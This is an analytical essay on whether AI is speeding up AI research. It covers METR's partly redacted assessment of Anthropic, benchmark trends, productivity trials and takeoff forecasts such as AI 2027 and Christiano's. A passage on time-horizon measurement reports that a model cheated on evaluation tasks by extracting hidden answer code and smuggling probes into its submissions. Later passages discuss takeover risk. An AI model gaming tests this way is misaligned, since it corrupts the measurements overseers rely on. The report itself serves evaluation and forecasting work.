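A chart of the tasks AI agents can complete unaided is better evidence of their autonomy than of how much they speed up research, because it can hide a lot of saved time. Suppose a task would take a researcher six hours, but an agent completes it after she spends half an hour correcting its mistakes. This counts as a failure on the chart, even though the agent saved her five and a half hours of work.

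Over much of the period in which OpenAI's chart showed no improvement, Anthropic's index rose from almost nothing to 26%. The companies' models may differ, but the two measures also track different things. Anthropic counts work that Claude does under supervision, while OpenAI's chart includes only what its models finish alone. AI could take over a growing share of supervised work for some time without getting much better at working alone. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, so it can't settle whether this happened at OpenAI.

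### Why staff reports are much higher

Anthropic's employees report gains much larger than a factor of two. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, according to gentic.news. By October, people who used the most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

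Infobae reports that METR considers the October answers very weak evidence. The answers came from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat program, and respondents put little effort into them. People also struggle to guess how long a task would have taken without AI, especially if they would never have attempted it.

METR had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for, among other things, its small sample, coarse answer options and the way it framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, such as METR's own tests of the model.

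Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds to the fourfold figure, arguing that well-informed staff would give a figure closer to 1.5. It asks Anthropic to state its leaders' estimate of the speed-up or let an outsider run the surveys.

Even an accurate figure for individual productivity would overstate the effect on AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of research, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, with the rest coming from more training compute and spending on data. For example, if algorithms account for 70% of progress and faster engineering makes them improve 1.25 times as fast, while the rest continues at the same pace, overall progress is less than 1.2 times as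 fast.

The same reasoning makes the 12-fold figure more plausible. If people's work has a one-third weight in research output and experiments have the rest, making people 12 times as productive raises output about 2.3-fold. If algorithms account for 70% of progress, the overall pace rises about 1.9-fold, close to METR's estimate. This may be a coincidence, since the weights are rough and the polls are unreliable. But it shows that METR's factor of two can be right without the staff having been wildly wrong.

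The amount of code that staff merge is a more objective measure, and at Anthropic it has risen eightfold. Kwa (2026) argues that this rise means coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, if a line of code is as useful and concise as it used to be. Others at METR disagree with him.

Suppose a researcher's output depends equally on code, analysis and ideas, and that more of one can partly make up for less of another. If she has eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else, her output doubles, because it grows with the cube root of the amount of code. But if AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, she effectively has only four times as much code, and her output rises by about 59%. Easier coding also encourages people to write programs that wouldn't have been worth the trouble before. The amount of merged code is therefore good evidence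 that people work differently, but much weaker evidence of how much faster they make discoveries.

### Where the estimate could be wrong

METR says it might have overestimated the acceleration, partly because Anthropic's progress during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace were 25% higher than that, the estimated acceleration would fall from 1.9-fold to about 1.5-fold, even though the recent models would be just as good.

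The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that it gives more weight than Epoch's to coding and to agentic tasks, where a model carries out many steps by itself. The index may therefore overstate how much faster Anthropic's models are improving at other work.

There is some evidence against this. According to gentic.news, Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest open-ended tasks had risen 50 percentage points to 76% by May 2026. However, that is also the company's own measure, and a success rate on a fixed set of tasks can't show whether progress on such work has doubled in speed.

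METR might also have underestimated the acceleration. Some of the growth rates it examined had risen further in the most recent data, and AECI scores have sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects on real work. Automating more research tasks could speed up progress again.

METR saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail, so it isn't confident in this conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, which makes this one of the hardest findings for outsiders to assess.

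### What Anthropic told the public

The redactions are the main reason to be cautious. METR admits the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Someone who saw all of it might reasonably reach a different conclusion.

METR doesn't accept payment for its work, though AI companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Investors might welcome news of rapid progress, so the company had commercial reasons to let METR publish the headline while hiding the methods behind it. The headline may still be right, but these incentives are another reason to want more of the evidence.

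In the redacted public version of its risk report, released in August, Anthropic described the gain from AI as significant but wrote that its research was not yet going twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. The public version left out Anthropic's central estimate, a speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

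METR said that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after the review came out, writing that, from her reading of it and of Anthropic's safety policy, the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

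The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to matter by itself. If the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, nobody can say with confidence which side of two it is on. The public statement was misleading because it sounded much more certain than the private one. Anthropic could have said that the factor was roughly two and that it didn't know whether the true figure was higher or lower.

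Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

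That is a serious argument, because publishing a list of the most effective methods could cause the acceleration that METR is worried about. It is less convincing for evidence such as the scores of a few unreleased models. Rivals could learn something from those scores about how far ahead Anthropic is, but much less about how to catch up.

Future assessments may be easier to check. On 15 October, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement that gives six METR employees office space and access to many internal systems. The company can't veto METR's findings on risks and can require only narrowly defined redactions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. McCandlish also promised that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis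 of how fast it was progressing and where it stood against its safety policy.

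## Do public measurements show AI progress speeding up?

Most people will never see the evidence behind METR's assessment of Anthropic, so they have to rely on the scores of released models, METR's time horizons and experiments on how much AI helps people with their work. These measurements show that progress sped up in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. They don't yet show a second acceleration across the industry.

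### The public index

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that, according to Epoch AI. The earlier rate is less certain because it relies partly on scores from before 2023, which Epoch considers very uncertain.

A later Epoch AI analysis used only models released since 2023 and compared reasoning models with the rest. Record-setting reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, while non-reasoning models gained 6. The trend line for reasoning models also started almost five points above the other line, or about nine months of progress at the old pace.

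Since then the pace has been steady. The best score rose 14.8 points a year from the first reasoning models to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, scored 167, which raises the rate since GPT-5 to about 16 points a year. Astra's score was 2 points above Epoch's trend line at the time, well within the normal scatter.

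Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI in November. Epoch's trend line stood at about 168 in mid-November, and its 90% interval for a new record ran from 164 to 174. Even if the pace had doubled in early June, the best score would only just have reached the top of that interval by then. The ECI therefore can't rule out an acceleration that began in mid-2026.

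### A steeper line or a rising curve?

Self-sustaining acceleration should make the trend keep getting steeper, whereas a single new method might steepen it only once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried to tell these patterns apart by fitting eight kinds of curve, including a straight line and a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, to four measures of capability. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test.

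On three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch couldn't rule them out or give a precise growth rate.

The fourth measure comes from WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models and could have missed a change. But companies also haven't trained models for such restricted conditions. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where companies can check answers automatically and train on them, so progress may have sped up much less in other kinds of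 work.

The 2024 acceleration is also weak evidence for a feedback loop, because people developed the methods that coincided with it when AI could still do little of the research. These methods were new ways of training models to reason and using more computing power on each answer. The episode does show that a new method can produce both a jump and a lasting increase in pace.

### Why Anthropic can speed up when the frontier doesn't

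METR concluded that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled since October 2025. The public frontier kept to its old trend over that period. Both findings can be right, and Epoch's public scores show some of Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic gained about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 points a year between Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which is 1.7 times as fast. The ratio falls to 1.4 if the comparison ends instead with Claude Opus 5, which came out in July with a slightly lower score than Fable 5.

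Part of this was catching up. Sonnet 4.5 scored three points less than GPT-5, the record holder at the time, whereas Fable 5 set a new record. A company that starts behind can improve faster than its rivals for a while without speeding up the frontier.

METR also saw models that Anthropic hadn't released, and it used Anthropic's own index, which may give more weight to coding. Neither the unreleased models nor the index affects the public record until a company releases a better model and Epoch scores it.

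The public scores are evidence that the pace of progress did not double across the whole industry in October 2025. At twice the old pace, the best score would have reached about 178 by early September 2026, 11 points above Astra's. The pace could have doubled only if companies were holding back their best models for almost five months longer than before.

Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested another public measure, the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It doesn't depend on a set of test questions that models eventually master. But a base model has been through only the first stage of training, so this measure would miss most of what made reasoning models better.

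### How fast is the time horizon growing?

METR's time horizon has also grown faster since 2024, but estimates of how much faster vary widely. Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. METR (2026) found a much larger one when it updated its tests in January. Naam cites Epoch's rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, which gives a third estimate.

| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to go from 5 to 160 hours |
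|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first estimate, 2019–2024 | 7 months | 3.3-fold | 35 months |
| METR's 2026 estimate, since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 22 months |
| METR's 2026 estimate, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 15 months |
| ECI trend of 14 points a year | 4.3 months | 7-fold | 21 months |

A 160-hour task is about a month of full-time work, and the date at which AI might do such tasks varies by more than a year and a half depending on the row used. The fastest estimate covers the shortest period and the fewest models, so one or two unusually good results can change it a lot. Seven-fold growth seems a safer figure, since the ECI and METR's longer series both support it.

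*METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it used only a small part of their computing power, but once it uses a large part, it can't grow much faster than their total supply of chips.

### Why the measurements stop at about 16 hours

To find a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks the model usually completes and longer ones it usually fails. The January update raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, out of 228, which is still very few for the best models. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the point where its success rate falls to half lies beyond the available data, and the estimate depends on the shape of the curve METR assumes.

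The results were already imprecise for shorter tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.4 hours). METR (2026) called the expanded set of tasks nearly saturated soon after introducing it. METR's public results tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. When Metavert checked the tracker's data on 6 October, the last logged update was from 8 May.

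Cheating makes the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the final tests would check.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but this removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The interval then ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

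METR says none of these figures is a robust measurement. Counting cheating attempts as failures can understate a model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for work it avoided. METR concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other benchmarks and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was a reasonable way to judge the model, but because METR used the trend to interpret the result, the result can't also show whether the trend has changed.

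### Benchmarks and real research

Even a perfectly measured time horizon would cover only tasks that a computer can score. Epoch's rule of thumb implies an 80% horizon of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 16 times the 15 minutes that Naam cites for OpenAI's own research tasks.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds newer data from OpenAI and Google. He reports that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's results, so the gap is widening. A widening gap matters more than a constant one because it would mean the benchmark overstates how quickly AI is becoming a better researcher. If real tasks stayed 16 times as hard, the two horizons would grow at the same rate, and AI would follow the same trend but reach each level of real work somewhat later.

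The newer data may have the same weakness as the old if researchers give better models harder problems. Results from testing each new model on the same set of real research tasks would be better evidence.

### Does AI make people faster?

In a 2025 trial, METR tested whether AI speeds up experienced programmers. The 16 participants had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

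With AI, these programmers took 119 minutes on a task that would have taken 100 minutes without it, and they thought they had taken about 80. The slowdown is a dated result, since it involved models from early 2025 and people who knew their code unusually well. The programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is more relevant today, because many estimates of AI's effect on research rely on asking people how much time it saves them.

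METR started a larger trial later in 2025. Programmers from the first trial now needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, while new recruits needed 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers didn't submit tasks they were unwilling to do without AI, so the trial missed some of the work where AI helped most. METR decided to change the trial's design because of this problem.

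### From faster tasks to a faster laboratory

A laboratory can gain much less than its staff save on individual tasks, partly because people change what they work on. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour, when it would have taken her eight hours without AI. She might report that AI made her eight times as fast. But if the chart was worth only two hours of her time, she would not have built it without AI, so she gained one hour rather than seven.

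Somebody also has to review the extra work. If a team has 40 hours a week for code changes, and each change takes three hours to write and one to review, the team completes ten changes a week. If AI then cuts the writing time to half an hour, but reviewing takes an hour and a half because nobody on the team wrote the code, the team completes 20. Writing is six times as fast, but output has only doubled, and reviewing takes up three quarters of the team's time.

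Finally, discoveries don't increase as fast as the number of experiments. A good researcher tests her most promising ideas first. Suppose her best ten ideas lead to two useful discoveries. If AI lets her test 40, the other 30 might lead to only one more. Even with enough chips to run four times as many experiments, she would make only one and a half times as many discoveries.

Measurements of individual tasks can also miss some of the benefit. A programmer who supervises four agents at once may finish each task no sooner than before but complete several in the same afternoon, so a trial that times one task at a time would record no gain.

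## What do the forecasting models and forecasters predict?

Forecasters have to estimate dates from these patchy measurements. Some use models that calculate how quickly AI will go from doing part of the research to doing all of it, while others rely mainly on judgement. Both kinds of forecast depend on a few uncertain inputs, and some forecasters have changed their estimates a lot in the past year.

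### A distance and a speed

Davidson's 2023 model estimates how long takeoff will last, meaning the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. His best guess is that the second requires 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) as the first. If effective compute grows fivefold a year, takeoff lasts 5.7 years, and if it grows a hundredfold a year, takeoff lasts two. Davidson thinks growth will probably be faster than fivefold and could reach a hundredfold.

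In Davidson's model, this speed comes from two processes. As AI becomes more useful, companies spend more on training and on research into chips and algorithms, and he uses standard economic equations to estimate how much progress that spending produces. AI also takes over some of the research. By the time AI could do 20% of the tasks in the whole economy, he expects it to do 20% to 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, which would make that research about 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. Better AI then takes over more tasks, which speeds up the research further. In his simulations, takeoff takes about 2.5 times as long without this automation.

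The distance is harder to estimate. Human brains have about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains, and a neural network three times as large takes roughly ten times as much computing power to train. If chimpanzees couldn't do 20% of human tasks, the distance might be only a factor of ten, which AI could cover in six months at the fastest speed. But machines may already do more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, using methods that were far from able to do the rest. AI might likewise do a fifth of today's tasks because it has memorised a lot, never gets tired and can practise on problems with checkable answers. The second argument looks stronger today, since AI solves famous mathematics problems but still can't do the job of Patel's video editor.

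Davidson's probabilities assume that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100:

| Version | Under 3 months | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess, whole economy | 10% | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Counting only tasks in AI research | Not given | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Whole economy, much less training compute needed | Not given | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Takeoff looks slower in the second row because AI automates AI research first. By the time it can do 20% of the economy's tasks, it can already do well over 20% of AI research. For the third row, Davidson cut his median estimate of the computing power needed to train fully capable AI by a factor of 100,000. He says none of these numbers is robust, least of all the 10% probability of a takeoff lasting under three months.

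It is too early to judge the model's predictions, because nobody has shown that AI has reached the 20% starting point. METR's estimate that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast does fall within the range Davidson expected around that point. But in 2023 he thought fully capable AI was unlikely before 2030. People who now expect it sooner are implicitly assuming that it takes much less computing power, or that progress is faster than he expected. In his model, both make takeoff faster, so the third row is more relevant than the first to anyone who accepts their dates.

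Davidson also separates what AI could do from what people use it for. If AI is aligned, he expects businesses to take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of tasks to over 95%. But a company might use its best systems for AI research instead of selling them. He gave a 15% chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity before it added $3 trillion a year to the world economy, a scenario close to the one Yudkowsky expects.

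### How big could a software surge be?

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 paper starts where the earlier model ends, when AI can do all AI research. They estimate how much progress would then come from better software alone, based on three inputs: the initial speed-up from full automation, the returns to further research and the distance to software's limits. They put the initial speed-up between 2 and 32 times, with a central value of 8. After simulating many combinations of the inputs, they give about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years' worth of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth in the same time.

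A simplified calculation shows how such figures arise. Suppose software efficiency normally triples every year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, so software provides about 42% of ordinary AI progress. If software research then runs eight times as fast for a year, it produces eight years' worth of software progress, which equals 3.4 years of ordinary overall progress. With a twofold speed-up, the software gains would equal less than one year of ordinary progress, and with a 32-fold speed-up, more than 13 years.

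This assumes that the pace stays constant after the initial speed-up. If the total elasticity is 0.8, progress slows again, and the eightfold speed-up produces only about two years' worth of progress. If it is 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into just over seven months. In that case, the size of the surge depends entirely on how far software is from its limits, which nobody has a good way to measure.

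So Davidson and Houlden's result is less extreme than either side of the old debate. Three years of progress in one year would be a serious acceleration, but a company would still have months to notice it. Ten years of progress in one year would be sudden by almost any standard.

### AI 2027

The best-known forecast of a sudden takeoff is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who wrote the note on definitions of takeoff, leads the group. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the co-authors, summarises the scenario. In it, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

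Eli Lifland, another co-author, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group chose a specific story to give people something to examine, even though a vaguer one would have been more likely to come true. The scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group started writing. Readers often took the scenario for a firm prediction, although the group thought that events could easily take longer.

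The takeoff forecast behind the scenario gives each milestone a research speed-up. Research would be 5 times as fast with AI that codes better than the best engineers, 25 times as fast with AI that can do all of AI research as well as the best people, 250 times as fast with AI that is far better than any human researcher, and 2,000 times as fast with superintelligence. To forecast the time between milestones, the group estimated how long people alone would need and divided that by the speed-up.

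Suppose people would need four years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher. If the speed-up rises steadily from 5 to 25 during this step, the step takes less than five months. If people would need 19 years for the next step and the speed-up rises from 25 to 250, that step takes less than four months. But if the speed-up rose only from 2 to 4 during the first step, the same four years of work would take about 17 months. The predicted takeoff is sudden mostly because of the assumed speed-ups, and nobody had good data on even the smallest of them when the group chose them.

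### How the model changed

The group replaced this method in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a three-stage simulation in which AI automates coding, then learns research taste, and then sets off an intelligence explosion. The new model predicted that coding would be fully automated three to five years later than the old one had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

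The model originally used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. The group defines an automated coder as AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had huge weaknesses. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially.

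They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the companies' engineers. They subtract one from the speed-up, because a speed-up of one means that AI makes no difference, and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. Suppose AI now makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast, and the remainder doubles every six months. The remainder has to rise from 0.5 to 19, which takes about 31 months. If AI already makes engineers four times as fast, it takes only about 16 months. Both starting points appear in the argument over Anthropic's staff surveys, so the speed-up is no easier to measure than the time horizon, though it is more relevant.

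The group's forecasts have moved a great deal:

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Before November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

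Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the April change mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizon and to how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was. When the group graded AI 2027 against events so far, it found that they were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the scenario's automated coder would arrive in 2028 instead of 2027.

### The November update

Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that if METR was right, AI was already speeding up progress as much as it does about five months later in the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers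 working without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to automate all white-collar work.

The April figure, that reality was running at 65% of the scenario's pace, was an overall grade for many predictions. The November figure, that reality was five months ahead, concerns only how much AI speeds up AI research at one company. AI could be ahead of the scenario on that measure and behind it on others, such as how much it can do without help.

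The change in the forecasts is much larger than the new evidence seems to justify. The update depends most on METR's report, and at the low end of METR's range, AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2, well below the figure the group used. The group also published quickly because it considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. But according to Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like this only about a 4% chance. If it really happened, he should change his forecast a lot.

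Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly less than 50% likely. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks people should have updated their views months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been openly describing the same acceleration.

METR's result surprised forecasters including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, Mowshowitz reports. In an August interview with Patel, Greenblatt predicted that AI would fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031. His median for AI that beats humans at any job it tries was about 2033, yet he thought the second milestone would probably follow within a year of the first. These forecasts are consistent if he leaves some room for futures where the last step takes many years, because those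 futures push the second median back without changing the most likely gap. Subtracting one median from the other would therefore make his takeoff seem at least twice as long as he expects.

### Has Christiano changed his mind?

Christiano was the main defender of gradual takeoff, so his latest predictions attracted a lot of attention. He gave three public lectures in November 2026, published with an introduction as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). He believes there is a high risk that AI will take over within three years, and some risk within 6 to 12 months. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

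That month he also told Patel there was a reasonable chance that companies would build AI "much better than humans at almost everything" within a year. Patel puts his estimate at one in three that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence that could overthrow the government will exist within a year. Both statements appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

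Three years earlier, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel described Christiano's timelines as relatively modest, at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The questions in the two interviews weren't identical, but Christiano clearly now expects powerful AI much sooner.

His main reason is recent progress in mathematics. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI produced more mathematical advances in October than the field saw in the previous decade. He thinks machine learning could advance as quickly. He accepts that it is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but it also gets far more money and attention. If the next four years bring as much progress as the years since 2018, he said, there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything.

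This is compatible with much of what he wrote in 2018, though his expected timing seems to have changed. He still expects a series of increasingly capable systems, and he treats the attack on Hugging Face as an early version of what a takeover attempt might look like. Mowshowitz says that, apart from the timing, this is close to the future Christiano might have described in 2016.

But his definition of a slow takeoff makes it hard to change only the date, because it requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Suppose superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027 and output doubles in 2028. If output had grown by 3% a year until then, it would have risen by less than 13% over the previous four years, so the takeoff would be fast. A slow takeoff would require a couple of years of extraordinary growth before the one-year doubling. For example, if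 output grew by 3% a year in 2026 and 2027, 30% in 2028 and 50% in 2029, it would just about double over those four years, and a one-year doubling in 2030 would then meet his definition.

His 2018 argument also relied on weaker AI transforming the world before much stronger AI arrived, and there is very little time left for that if superintelligence is only a year away. He may still be right that capability rises smoothly, but he may have overestimated how much the economy would change first. He admits he has no quantitative model of the takeover risk and no similar past events to learn from, so his probabilities are best read as the judgement of someone who has thought about this for a long time.

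### The sceptics

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records, and gets much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The survey uses a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

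That would leave more than two decades between AI that writes most of Anthropic's code and AI that is better than most professionals at every desk job. So most of the panel didn't expect today's feedback loop to cause runaway progress. The forecast doesn't quite rule out a sudden takeoff, since progress could be slow until the 2040s and very fast afterwards.

The institute's forecasters have a record of underestimating AI. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. In 2026, the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. It also surveyed the panel in April and May, before METR's assessment and most of the year's advances in mathematics. These are good reasons to expect AI to arrive earlier than the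 panel predicts, but weaker reasons to trust the most aggressive forecasts, since people who are good at predicting benchmark scores can still be wrong about what those scores mean for work.

Naam makes this second criticism of AI 2027 because the task lengths it projected are now much longer than those in OpenAI's real research. Influential forecasts predict that by 2027 AI will complete tasks that would take a person years. He doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no real-world data when they built their models, but he thinks they should use it now.

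Naam's data come mostly from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable detail. The AI Futures Project's November update is mostly about Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they cover. Naam also counts only what AI finishes alone, so his chart could keep showing weak results for a while even if AI assistance were rapidly speeding up research.

Some people who expect rapid progress still predict later dates than the AI Futures Project does. In an interview described in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*, Patel discusses his prediction that AI will at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

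### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine came from universities, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether AI would automate AI research, what path this would take, how companies would use such systems, and what governments should do.

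Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement. But in 16 of the interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth. They mentioned computing power as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI.

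These numbers are less informative than they look, partly because of how Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion. They told participants it meant AI building ever better AI, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities", until the process no longer needed people. But AI capabilities can grow exponentially without growing any faster than they do now, so a participant could consider an explosion likely and still expect a gradual takeoff. One researcher at a leading company took roughly this view, saying that people imagine self-improvement will suddenly work one day, when it is already happening bit by bit.

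The clearest disagreement was between company and university researchers. Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvement. University researchers were divided, and several thought that AI would first need a conceptual breakthrough. One doctoral student pointed out that even experts often can't recognise a groundbreaking idea in advance, so it would be hard to train AI to recognise one.

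Company researchers have the advantage of seeing unreleased models and having watched earlier objections fail. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies have to impress investors. University researchers face different pressures. One participant said that anyone who raised the subject there risked looking like a crackpot, and another said that academics show they understand something by criticizing it. Events since the interviews seem to justify the company researchers' confidence about coding and mathematics, but they haven't settled the doubts about research ideas.

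The study can't show how common any of these opinions are. Participants recommended other participants, and Field did the main analysis alone, with Claude sorting some of the answers into categories. The interviews also took place more than a year before METR's report, so some participants have probably changed their minds.

### The same date, a different takeoff

In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra argues that people who agree on when AI will automate research could still disagree about almost everything that happens afterwards. She imagines that in mid-2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace these fields would then make in each calendar year.

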